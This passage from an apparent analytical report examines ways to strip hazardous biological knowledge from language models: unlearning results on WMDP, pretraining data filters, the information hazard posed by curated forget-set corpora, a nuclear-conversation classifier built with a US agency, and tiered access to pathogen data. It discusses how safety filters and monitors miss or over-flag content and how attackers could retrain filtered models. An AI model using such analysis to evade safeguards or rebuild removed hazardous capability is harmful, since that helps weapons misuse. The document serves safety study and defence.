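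Their remedy is to question the model about a person repeatedly and build the forget set from the answers that stay the same. For hazardous subjects, this would mean having a model write down the most dangerous things it knows. A safer approach might be to use harmless questions to find out which topics the model knows well, and then include published papers only on those topics.

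## Where to draw the line between hazardous and ordinary science

Even hazardous papers contain a lot of ordinary science, so a model will probably lose some of it however carefully a developer chooses the forget set. Researchers can measure this loss by testing the model on neighbouring subjects before and after unlearning.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Li and colleagues did this with subject exams from MMLU. In the first release of their paper, they used CUT to unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, then tested two subjects near each target. Guessing alone scores 25%, so the useful comparison is how much of its above-chance accuracy a model lost. If it scores $b$ per cent before unlearning and $a$ per cent after, that share is

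$$\frac{b-a}{b-25}$$

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Share lost | Yi-34B | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% → 29.3% | 89% | 76.3% → 30.9% | 88% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 22.9% | All | 56.6% → 27.7% | 91% |
| College biology | 65.3% → 64.6% | 2% | 88.2% → 81.9% | 10% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% → 24.9% | All | 45.8% → 29.2% | 80% |
| Computer security | 63.0% → 50.0% | 34% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 64% |
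| College computer science | 50.0% → 47.0% | 12% | 67.0% → 52.0% | 36% |

After unlearning with CUT, Zephyr-7B kept nearly all of its college biology but lost all the knowledge it had shown on the virology exam, which Li and colleagues describe as introductory. In effect, CUT drew the line between virology and the rest of biology, when it should have drawn it somewhere within virology.

This was still an improvement on older methods. One of these, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the parameters that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. It removed only 25% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy on WMDP biology but 41% of its above-chance accuracy on college biology, which the researchers wanted to keep.

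The larger model's performance fell more in the general subjects, including by over a third in college computer science. That may be because it performed better to begin with, or because Li and colleagues tuned the method separately for each model. Two models are too few to tell, but developers should not assume that a small model's side effects predict those of a large one.

### The same problem in law

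When Li and colleagues used CUT to unlearn international and professional law, accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Nobody thinks a model should lose its knowledge of jurisprudence for safety's sake, so trials with harmless subjects like these rule out defending the virology result on the grounds that even introductory virology is slightly hazardous. The published version of the paper replaced CUT with RMU, which allows a comparison of the two methods.

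| Subject to remove | Subject to keep | Share of the kept subject lost with CUT | Share lost with RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Jurisprudence | 84% | 74% |
| Economics | Econometrics | 43% | 21% |
| Physics | Mathematics | 11% | 56% |

Changing the method from CUT to RMU halved the damage to econometrics but increased the damage to mathematics about fivefold. The mathematics figures exaggerate the difference because the model started less than 10 points above chance. The line between hazardous and ordinary science therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the documents. The two versions' results on WMDP biology are fairly similar. RMU removed 84% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy on the revised questions, compared with 89% for CUT on the original ones.

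Jurisprudence and professional law share most of their vocabulary and many of their ideas, as do harmless and hazardous virology. Mathematics and physics share less vocabulary, but physics problems usually require mathematics. A developer who wants to predict how much unlearning one subject will damage a model's knowledge of another probably has to consider both what the subjects share and whether one depends on the other.

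### Why general text worked better as the retain set

CUT did better with Wikitext as the retain set than with general biology papers, even though including the neighbouring science seems the obvious way to protect it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model relearning what it is supposed to forget when the retain set is close to the forget set.

The loss functions show how this can happen. Take an extreme case, in which a forget passage and a retain passage are so similar that the model gives both the same activation, $h$, and cannot learn to tell them apart. After training, both have some new activation, $z$. The forget term pulls $z$ towards the target, $s$, and the retain term pulls it back towards $h$:

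$$\|z-s\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|z-h\|_2^2$$

This sum is smallest at

$$z = \frac{s+\alpha h}{1+\alpha}$$

No weight protects the harmless passage while disrupting the hazardous one. With the weight of 1,200 that Li and colleagues chose for RMU on Zephyr-7B, $z$ moves only 1/1,201 of the way towards the target, so the model forgets almost nothing. With a weight of 1, $z$ moves halfway, and the model partly forgets both passages.

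Real hazardous and ordinary passages differ, and a better method might learn to use the differences. When Wikitext is the text to be retained, forgetting and retaining hardly conflict, because few encyclopaedia articles resemble a specialist virology paper. The model can then forget the hazardous papers almost completely, but nothing in the loss protects ordinary virology. How far the forgetting spreads depends on which texts the model happens to process in similar ways, rather than on an expert's judgement.

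### A filter made from the WMDP papers

Filtering pretraining data avoids this conflict because it has no opposing loss terms. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues built filters of different strengths and trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They wanted to safeguard models that anyone can download, but the series also provides useful evidence on how broadly a developer needs to filter.

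The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. To build the list, the researchers used a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to search 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set for scientific terms that seldom appear in general text. They used the same model to check whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. They also counted each term's occurrences in the forget set and in WMDP's general biology papers, and kept only terms with at least 40% of those occurrences in the forget set.

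A term can pass the 40% test even if most of its occurrences are in ordinary biology papers. The researchers published a random sample of 100 terms, which includes common laboratory supplies, immune cells and a standard type of vaccine. Two such terms could easily appear together in a hospital leaflet.

The second stage is a much smaller language model, ModernBERT-Large, which the researchers trained to estimate the probability that a flagged document contains proxy knowledge. Its 198,184 training examples included the WMDP papers and general biology papers. To prepare it for other kinds of text, the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also added web documents that Llama 3.3 had labelled.

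They rewrote every hazardous paper three times but only a sample of the harmless ones, so about 71% of the rewritten examples were in the hazardous class. The classifier may therefore have learned to rate biology lectures and exams as more suspicious than biology papers, which would be an unfortunate bias in a filter meant to preserve teaching material. The labelled web documents would have reduced the bias, though it's hard to know by how much.

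### How much ordinary text the filters removed

The keyword list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training collection, or roughly 35 million of 410 million. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it caught about 98% of documents labelled hazardous. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that belonged to the hazardous class, was 58% on the WMDP papers and 44% when the test also included labelled web documents.

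Even 44% is probably much too high for the web, because the test contained thousands of hazardous papers. The labels collected for the classifier give a better estimate: of about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged, Llama 3.3 classified only 8,538, or 11%, as hazardous. If these documents are typical, a keyword-only filter removes about eight ordinary documents for each hazardous one.

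The classifier can reduce these losses, depending on how certain it has to be before a document goes. Let $p$ be the probability that a document is hazardous, $C_h$ the cost of leaving a hazardous document in, and $C_o$ the cost of removing an ordinary one. Removal is the better choice when $p\,C_h$ is greater than $(1-p)\,C_o$, or in other words when

$$p > \frac{C_o}{C_o + C_h}$$

O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105 for most of their filters. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, this treats missing a hazardous document as about 94 times as bad as removing an ordinary one, though they did not derive the threshold from such a judgement. They report that it removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage of training, and that they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

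They also made an "extra weak" filter with a threshold of 0.5, which weights the two mistakes equally. It removed 0.94% of the main collection. If 11% of the flagged 8.42% are hazardous, the true share is about 0.93% to 0.96%, so this filter removes roughly as many documents as Llama 3.3 would. The agreement suggests that the stricter filters remove mostly ordinary text, though it is not independent confirmation, because the classifier learned partly from Llama's labels.

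### What the broader filters achieved

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text in the main stage, then on 50 billion tokens with a higher proportion of academic and instructional text in the final stage. For the model they call weakly filtered, they applied the full keyword filter in the main stage and the milder filter only in the final stage, so it isn't an example of narrow filtering.

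The table gives all the combinations in their main comparison. Both biology columns use the corrected versions of WMDP's questions, which reduce the effect of shortcuts. The general score averages MMLU with three tests of everyday reasoning and reading.

| Main stage | Final stage | Biology, robust multiple choice | Biology, cloze | MMLU | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
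| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

(The robust scores differ by up to 0.7 points from those in another of the team's tables, probably because of small differences between test runs.)

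All four filters greatly reduced proxy knowledge. Compared with the unfiltered model, they cut above-chance accuracy by 84% to 100% in the cloze format, where the model doesn't see the options, but by only 35% to 50% in the multiple-choice format. The true reduction in knowledge probably lies between these ranges, since each format distorts the measurement in its own way.

The broadest filter was not clearly the most effective. Using keywords alone throughout removed 9.36% of the final stage's documents and gave the lowest cloze score. The multiple-choice score was lowest when the classifier was added in the final stage, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. With 868 questions, each multiple-choice score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so most of the differences between filters could be noise. The extra documents that the broadest filter removed seem to have contributed little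 to the models' hazardous knowledge.

The removed documents may have contributed to general knowledge. Both models that used only keyword filtering in the final stage of training scored about 1.7 points lower on MMLU than the unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model scored 44.8%, the best result for a filtered model and almost the same as without a filter. In its final stage, the researchers had replaced the removed documents with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same.

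Replacement could therefore plausibly explain the better MMLU score, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because the weakly filtered model also lost fewer documents. A cleaner test would remove the same documents from the training data of two models, then replace them with science documents for one model and ordinary web pages for the other.

The general score rose from 56.1% to 57.9%, but nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. There is no obvious reason why removing virology would help with that, so the gain shouldn't be taken as evidence that filtering improves a model.

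### The science missing from the tests

Whether filtering preserved general ability depends on what counts as general. O'Brien and colleagues measured it with one version of MMLU that had no biology subjects and another that had only high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because these subjects overlap too much with WMDP. Their claim of no apparent net loss covers abilities outside biology.

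Li and colleagues took the fall in the virology exam score as evidence that CUT had removed too much. O'Brien and colleagues considered the same exam too close to the target to count as ordinary science. A filter that erased introductory virology would therefore look damaging by the first standard and harmless by the second. Neither standard is wrong in itself, but a company that wants to serve medical students needs the virology score, and it should decide before the experiment whether a fall counts as success or damage.

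O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments need careful boundaries and that dual-use knowledge leaves grey areas. They used WMDP as their target rather than trying to settle these boundaries. Its forget set supplied their keywords and many of the classifier's examples, so their filter closely matches WMDP's definition of hazard. The filter might work less well on a list of topics from another threat model.

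The models were also weak by the standards of commercial systems. The researchers stopped training at about 50% accuracy on the original WMDP biology questions and used the rest of their compute to compare filters. An unfiltered model that scores 45% on MMLU has little advanced science to lose, so the small losses in the table may be a poor guide to what filtering would do to a model that can help with research. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss. They think better engineering can produce a more accurate classifier, which seems reasonable for documents that everyone would classify the same way, but it won't settle how to classify the documents that experts dispute.

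### The dispute over narrow and broad filters

Anthropic's filtering study also reported gains in 2025. But in early 2026, Jerry Wei, an Anthropic employee, wrote that narrow filtering had small effects and that broad filtering would remove too much science. If he is right on both counts, no filter setting is worth using, because a narrow filter barely works as a safeguard and a broad one makes the model bad at biology.

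A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team replied to Wei, raising the choice of replacement data, details missing from his account, and the possibility of separate models for vetted users.

The published scores from *Deep Ignorance* don't contradict Wei on narrow filtering. Every filter in the main comparison was broad, because it either used keywords alone or used a classifier that removed anything with more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. The extra weak filter would be a much better test, since it removed only about a ninth as much of the main collection as keywords alone. O'Brien and colleagues released the model trained with that filter but left it out of the comparison. A low biology score for that model would be strong evidence against Wei, at least for small models, and a score near the unfiltered model's would support him.

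There is some reason to expect narrow filtering to work. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other studies in which removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate, but they suggest that filtering suits knowledge better than behaviour, because scientific facts are precise and come from a small subset of documents, whereas rudeness requires no particular knowledge. If hazardous knowledge does come from a small subset, removing that subset should be enough. But a narrow filter also leaves a capable model more ordinary science from which to work out the missing facts.

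Wei's claim that broad filtering removes too much science is harder to assess. The MMLU losses in *Deep Ignorance* were under 2 points, which suggests otherwise, but those scores come from small models and don't show how much was lost in the subjects where the losses should be greatest. A far more capable model could become much worse at virology or drug research and still get almost the same MMLU score, so Wei's concern is compatible with O'Brien's results.

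How much a filter harms a model depends partly on what the model is trained on instead. If a company replaces biology papers with general web pages, the model sees less science overall, and a lower biology score then reflects both the filter and the poorer replacement data. The comparison in *Deep Ignorance* is consistent with this, though it is weak evidence for the reasons already given. Replacement also has a limit, because more papers on plant biology will not restore a model's knowledge of viral infections if the filter removes most of the documents about them.

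O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method or how they judged the result. Words like "narrow" and "small" mean little without numbers. A filter that removes 1% of documents could be broad if only 0.01% are hazardous, and a 3-point drop in an exam score is large for a model that starts 6 points above chance but small for one that starts 60 points above it. Companies have some reason not to publish their keyword lists, but percentages and exam scores would reveal little.

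### Drawing the line inside a document

Part of the dispute comes from treating a document as the smallest thing a filter can remove. O'Brien and colleagues divided long documents into pieces for the classifier, but if any piece exceeded the threshold, they removed the whole document. A textbook with one worrying passage would therefore disappear along with its chapters on vaccination and hygiene. This rule also makes long documents more likely to go, simply because they have more pieces. Suppose that the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces, independently of each other. It would then remove 2% of one-piece documents, but

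$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

of those with 20 pieces. Real pieces of one document resemble each other, so the effect would be smaller, but textbooks and review articles are exactly the sort of long documents that teach ordinary science well.

Token-level filtering is meant to avoid this by removing only the hazardous words or passages. In principle, a model could then learn the introduction to a virology paper without learning the hazardous part of its results. But someone has to label the passages, and experts already disagree about whether whole tasks and papers are hazardous. The remaining text may also reveal much of what was removed. A paper's discussion section usually repeats its findings, so a classifier would have to detect a hazardous result in both places.

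Other researchers try to confine hazardous knowledge to a particular set of parameters during training, so that a developer can delete them afterwards. This is attractive because training one model would produce two versions, one with the disputed science and one without. Labeling mistakes could still put harmless knowledge in the removable parameters and leave hazardous knowledge outside them.

### Separate models for vetted users

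If vetted scientists can use a complete model, developers can remove more science from the public version and do less harm. Suppose a developer considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad, so the threshold is 0.5. If vetted access then avoids 90% of the harm from removing ordinary documents, $C_o$ falls to a tenth of what it was and the threshold falls to about 0.09. This makes a broader filter reasonable without any change in which knowledge the developer considers dangerous.

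But it matters who bears the remaining 10%. A secondary-school teacher, an independent researcher or a student in a country where the company has no staff will find it much harder to prove who they are than a professor at a large university. They are also likely to ask about introductory virology, the part of ordinary science that CUT damaged most. A developer who relies on vetting should therefore test the public model on the questions that unvetted users ask.

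The extra work also depends on how the developer produces the two versions. With unlearning, as Li and colleagues propose, the complete model already exists and only the public version needs extra training. With pretraining filtering, separate models require at least some duplicate training. Running the filter takes less than 1% of the computation used to train a model, but each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about five days to train on 128 specialised processors. A company training a much larger model would need far more computation for a second complete run. It would also have to set the boundary before training, so if experts later decide that the filter removed too much, correcting the mistake may mean training again.

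O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement for companies that keep control of their models. Everyone would use the same filtered model, but only trusted users could connect it to databases of dual-use knowledge. This would work because filtered models can still use hazardous information that appears in the prompt, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering as a safeguard. The company could correct the boundary by adding or removing documents, without retraining the model. It could also give a vaccine researcher access to one part of virology and keep the rest closed.

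The disadvantage is that a model with a reference library may miss connections that a model trained on the subject would notice. It may answer a question about a single paper well but overlook a link between two papers that nobody asked it to retrieve. O'Brien and colleagues showed only that their models could answer multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained the relevant text, which is much easier than doing research. None of these arrangements works for a model that anyone can download, because other people can copy whatever the developer gives to vetted users.

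## The risk created by the corpus itself

A good forget set would be useful to an attacker as well as to a developer, because experts have chosen the topics, found the documents and discarded most of what is irrelevant. The forget set is therefore an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) take this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, and argue that in biology, information is increasingly a greater security concern than materials.

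A corpus can create a risk even if the information in it is not secret. WMDP's biology forget set consists of published papers, but researchers have to apply for a copy, which restricts access to the selection of papers.

### How public papers become more dangerous together

Sorting saves a reader time. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues built from WMDP's papers flagged only 8.42% of the documents in their main training collection, so someone who opened documents at random would mostly find nothing relevant. People don't search at random, and a trained virologist could find many of the relevant papers without help, so sorting saves the most time for people who don't know what to look for. Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that publicizing an easily discovered hazard adds little risk if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, but can be dangerous if they are numerous and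 unskilled, because many of them would never have found it alone.

Publicity can create a hazard even when experts learn nothing new. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) discusses researchers who assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially made DNA. Specialists already knew this was possible because others had assembled far larger genomes. Most people would not have connected that earlier work with dangerous viruses, but news reports about horsepox made the connection explicit.

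Esvelt also rejects the common defence that a fact is already public. He argues that citations of public hazards add up, as in a tragedy of the commons, even though each one seems nearly harmless. He deliberately left the references out of his own paragraph on the subject. By this reasoning, a list of 24,453 relevant papers poses a serious risk even if anyone can read each one. Esvelt later co-authored the WMDP paper, which cites his article and the one by Lewis and colleagues to explain why the team collected proxy questions instead of directly hazardous ones.

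Compilation also matters because most harmful projects require several pieces of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a puzzle, in which one piece is less hazardous the more of the others are still unknown, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. Suppose that a project needs five pieces and that someone has a 50% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance of finding all five is

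$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

If a sorted collection raises the chance for each piece to 90%, the total becomes

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

Although the collection has made each piece less than twice as easy to find, it has made the complete set about 19 times as easy to find. This calculation exaggerates the danger if the hardest piece is tacit knowledge, as Lewis and colleagues say it may be. No collection of papers would supply that piece, so the complete set would remain hard to find.

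A review that judges items one at a time, as WMDP's did, can't remove a hazard that comes from their arrangement. Every question could pass while the set as a whole showed a reader which subjects to study and in what order. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use" and offer their review for sensitive information as the remedy, but that review reduces only the hazard of the individual questions.

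A forget set can also help someone who never reads it, because they can use it to teach a model the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on WMDP's biology papers to test whether the models could resist learning what the filter had removed.

### What each protection costs

WMDP's questions are public but its biology corpus is not, so a researcher without the corpus can test a model but cannot repeat the unlearning. Other teams have obtained and used the corpus, so the application form doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle to serious research. But every approved copy could leak, so the protection depends on the least careful recipient. Restricting the corpus may also encourage bad experiments, because the questions are easier to get. This could be one reason why *EvoMU* trained on the questions it used as its test.

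Withholding the 122 biology questions does more harm, because nobody outside the project can check the main evidence that unlearning extends to more sensitive knowledge. O'Brien's team found the longest-answer flaw in the public questions only because those were available, and similar mistakes in the withheld questions could go unnoticed.

Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which secrecy delayed the discovery that a threat was smaller than it looked. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution, which also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

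Li and colleagues do not publish a record of which paper produced which WMDP question. Such a record would be somewhat useful to an attacker because it would identify the papers that experts found most worth asking about. Without it, however, other researchers can't remove the source papers from the forget set and check whether unlearning still lowers the score, so they can't tell how much the result depends on the model having trained on the pages that contain the answers.

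The team was more open about its cybersecurity corpus than its biology corpus. The paper prints the cybersecurity search terms and the instructions for the model that graded the passages, so another group could run a similar search, although GitHub's contents will have changed. For biology, the only keywords it gives are the names of the six categories, so nobody can rebuild the corpus from the description. This may be deliberate caution or incomplete reporting.

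Lawyers also assessed the benchmark under two sets of US export controls. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military goods and technical data, and the Export Administration Regulations cover a wider range of goods and technology, including many with civilian uses. Li and colleagues do not say whether the lawyers asked for any changes, so other teams can't use the review to tell where the legal limit lies. A team in another country would face different laws and might produce a different benchmark from the same threat model.

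Compliance with export law is also weak evidence that a corpus is safe, because these laws were not designed for biological research. The Dutch government tried to apply export controls to the H5N1 work, and Lewis and colleagues note that critics consider both export controls and security classification unsuitable for the biological sciences.

O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but, "in an abundance of caution", not the documents that their filters had removed. Those documents came from ordinary training collections, so here too the restriction conceals which ones were selected. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how much of the removed text was ordinary science, which is the main question in the dispute over narrow and broad filters. As a partial remedy, the team could give a few independent virologists a random sample of 500 removed documents and publish only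 the share that they considered harmless. The sampling error would be about 4 percentage points, and readers of the result wouldn't see any hazardous documents.

Esvelt proposed a more thorough solution to a related problem. Companies that make synthetic DNA need a database of dangerous sequences to screen their orders, but anyone who obtained the database would have a catalogue of those sequences. He suggested having experts add entries without knowing what the others have added, and comparing orders with the database in encrypted form. A forget set cannot easily work like this, because a model has to train on readable text and whoever runs the training needs all of it.

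One clear advantage of restrictions is that the owner can relax them later, whereas publication is permanent. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can become more hazardous as the technology needed to use it gets cheaper, so a corpus that seems safe to publish now may not be safe in ten years.

### Whether collecting the data is a barrier in itself

O'Brien and colleagues take some reassurance from how difficult such a corpus is to make. Their filtered models withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of WMDP's biology papers. They admit this is not a large amount, and that someone able to run a little training could cheaply run more, but they expect the supply of good data to become the obstacle. Because WMDP cost over $200,000, they infer that collecting high-quality training data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. A genuinely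 hazardous collection might be even harder to assemble, because fewer people have the expertise.

The $200,000 that Li and colleagues report is a poor guide to an attacker's costs. It is the cost of developing the questions, and they give no separate figure for the papers. Much of the work went into checking quality and excluding sensitive material, whereas an attacker wouldn't need questions and would want to keep the sensitive material.

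Even if the estimate is right, the cost would stop only some attackers. The small group in *STREAM (ChemBio)*'s example has about $15,000 and could not afford tens of thousands, but a state programme easily could.

The need for expertise is a better argument than the need for money. Someone who can identify the right papers, recognise their errors and notice what is missing probably understands the subject well enough not to need much help from a language model. The people who would gain most from a hazardous corpus are therefore the least able to make one. But Lewis and colleagues warn that information can substitute for other resources, and a finished corpus substitutes for the expertise that went into it. The barrier lasts only until someone competent shares a corpus, even one built for safety research, which is a reason to restrict access to existing corpora.

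O'Brien and colleagues concede that the relationship between the effort spent on a hazardous dataset and its effectiveness for training "is not well understood". Work on generated forget sets suggests that documents made with little effort can sometimes replace more laborious ones for unlearning, but documents that work for unlearning may not be good enough to teach a model the subject.

Researchers could study this risk safely with a harmless subject such as economics. They could filter economics out of a model's training data, build several economics collections with different amounts of effort, and measure how much the model learned from each. If the model learned almost as much from a collection made in an afternoon as from one made by specialists, the difficulty of assembling a corpus would be a weak barrier. A large difference would support the argument that a carefully built corpus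 creates risk, though economics and weapons biology may differ in how much of the useful knowledge is written down.

### Nuclear weapons and the secret specification

WMDP has no nuclear section. Much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so a private consortium would have struggled to write good questions, and its experts could not have publicly explained why they rejected any. Anyone defining hazardous nuclear knowledge for an AI company faces the same difficulty, because the people who know which information is dangerous are not allowed to describe it fully.

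In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier as a partial solution for monitoring conversations with its model, Claude. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The classifier is meant to separate conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic and the agency had worked together for more than a year on using Claude safely in top secret environments.

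NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then used what they learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, at a level of classification that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial test prompts from examples the agency supplied. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results back. The agency checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the process.

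The agency could therefore judge the results against everything it knew without explaining its reasons. Because the prompts were artificial, the company also did not have to show the government its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones and was right about 96.2% overall. These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. If $h$ is the share of harmful prompts and all the errors were missed harmful ones, then

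$$(1-0.948)\,h = 1-0.962, \qquad h \approx 0.73$$

Nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, leaving only about 80 harmless ones in a test of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80. Real conversations about nuclear weapons are mostly harmless, so even that error rate could produce more false alarms than correct flags.

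The classifier did raise false alarms once it was monitoring a share of real conversations. During events in the Middle East that brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current affairs. Anthropic reports that a second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the testers' prompts were deliberately alarming and so probably easier to detect than a careful attacker's.

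Secrecy makes the specification much harder to assess than WMDP's. Outsiders can't see the indicators, so they can't tell whether the list covers too much or too little. The company may not know either, because the shareable list could leave out the most sensitive indicators. In that case the list, much like WMDP's questions, is a less sensitive proxy for a standard that can't be released. The main difference is that the agency knows the full standard and can compare the results with it, whereas no outside body has done this for WMDP.

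The method would not transfer easily to unlearning. A classifier can recognise a dangerous conversation from indicators and examples, but unlearning needs a forget set. The government could not give a company a forget set of secret documents. If it ran the unlearning in its own facilities, it would have to consider whether the resulting model still contained traces of those documents. A forget set of public nuclear documents would avoid this problem, but choosing the documents well would again reveal which ones matter.

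### Graded access to biological data

Biology has no comparable body of secret knowledge, because researchers publish most of their findings. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose restricting a small part of the data from the start. They are mainly concerned with models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences, rather than with chatbots. Developers have already excluded viral data when training two such models, ESM3 for proteins and Evo 2 for genomes, which made both worse at tasks involving viruses. But as Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's authors, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), developers have to guess which data pose a meaningful risk because there is no expert-backed guidance.

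The proposal sorts data into five biosecurity data levels, according to what a model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi | Managed access with activity logs and download limits |
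| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity and hardware keys |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses from families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Enhanced versions of such traits in families likely to cause human pandemics | Advance screening and the strictest monitoring |

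The names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the scales are unrelated, so level 4 data do not have to come from a level 4 laboratory.

Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels hypotheses. They assume that a model's abilities closely follow the information in its training data, and in particular that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If models can generalise that far, the most dangerous abilities could come from data on the lower levels, and they say the scheme would then need revision. WMDP's use of proxies relies on a similar assumption about which knowledge leads to which ability, and that assumption has also had little testing.

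The rules would apply only to new data, so they would not cover a forget set made from papers that are already public. This limit avoids a mistake that Lewis and colleagues describe, in which public argument over suppressing a finding draws attention to it. Under the proposal, scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Still, a level 4 label would reveal to everyone which datasets experts consider most dangerous, just as inclusion in a forget set does. The scheme therefore depends more on restricting access to dangerous data than on hiding which data are dangerous.

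Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The board would be neither hostile to scientists nor responsible for funding them, which would avoid the conflict of interest that Michael Osterholm saw in the H5N1 review. They also want objective criteria, such as the virus family and the quantity of data, so that two committees would reach the same decision. This should make classification more consistent than it was in WMDP, where experts applied their own risk models. The rules would also bind privately funded scientists, and researchers could appeal.

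*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), the version of the proposal published in *Science*, recommends that governments reassess the restrictions regularly and keep them narrow. The most practical worry appears in the title of a University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That exemption would help only after officials had recognised the outbreak as significant, and scientists often need to share data for that to happen.

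*Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), a memo by a policy fellow at the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, also proposes managed access, but for a different reason. American biological data sit in separate collections that don't work together, and Judd thinks this harms research and competitiveness as well as security. Scientists may accept controls more readily if the same system makes data easier to use. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls*, an undated page from an organisation that trains people in AI safety, claims that nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm that controls would provide more time. The ESM3 and Evo 2 results are relevant, but they show only that missing data weaken a model, and a determined group might get the data elsewhere.

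For the highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, in which approved users bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY already does this with health records in England. The same arrangement could remove much of the disadvantage of WMDP's secrecy, because a researcher could submit an unlearned model and receive its score on the 122 withheld questions without seeing them.

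Running the unlearning itself in such an environment would be more awkward, because the proposal would stop users from exporting the parameters of any model trained on high-hazard data. Unlearning also trains a model on hazardous documents, in order to remove the knowledge they contain, so the rule would keep the safer model in the environment unless the board made an exception.

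## Whether removing proxy knowledge reduces misuse

A low WMDP score after unlearning can support three different claims. The weakest is that the model does worse on the proxy questions. A stronger claim is that it knows less about the hazardous subject. That depends on whether forgetting extends from the proxy to the hazardous material, as it seemed to on the 122 withheld questions. The claim that matters for safety is that a malicious user gets less help. This claim needs separate evidence, because a model can know less without becoming less useful to an attacker.

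What has to fall is uplift. For a person attempting some task with the help of a model $M$, it can be written as

$$U(M) = P(\text{success with } M) - P(\text{success without } M)$$

where the person has the same other resources in both cases, such as a library, a search engine and a laboratory. If $M'$ is the model after unlearning, removal reduces misuse only if $U(M')$ is lower than $U(M)$. WMDP accuracy does not appear in the formula. If an attacker would fail at the laboratory bench whatever a model told them, both uplifts are zero, and a fall in accuracy from 64% to 31% changes nothing.

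### Why an ignorant model should help less

The common-sense argument for removal, which O'Brien and colleagues make in their announcement of *Deep Ignorance*, is that a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject is unlikely to be much use, even if it never refuses. Its advice would be vague or wrong, and a beginner would have trouble telling which parts to ignore.

A low score on a test of proxy knowledge is more informative than a high one. A model that lacks the basics of virology is unlikely to guide anyone through an experiment, but a model that knows them may still be a poor guide.

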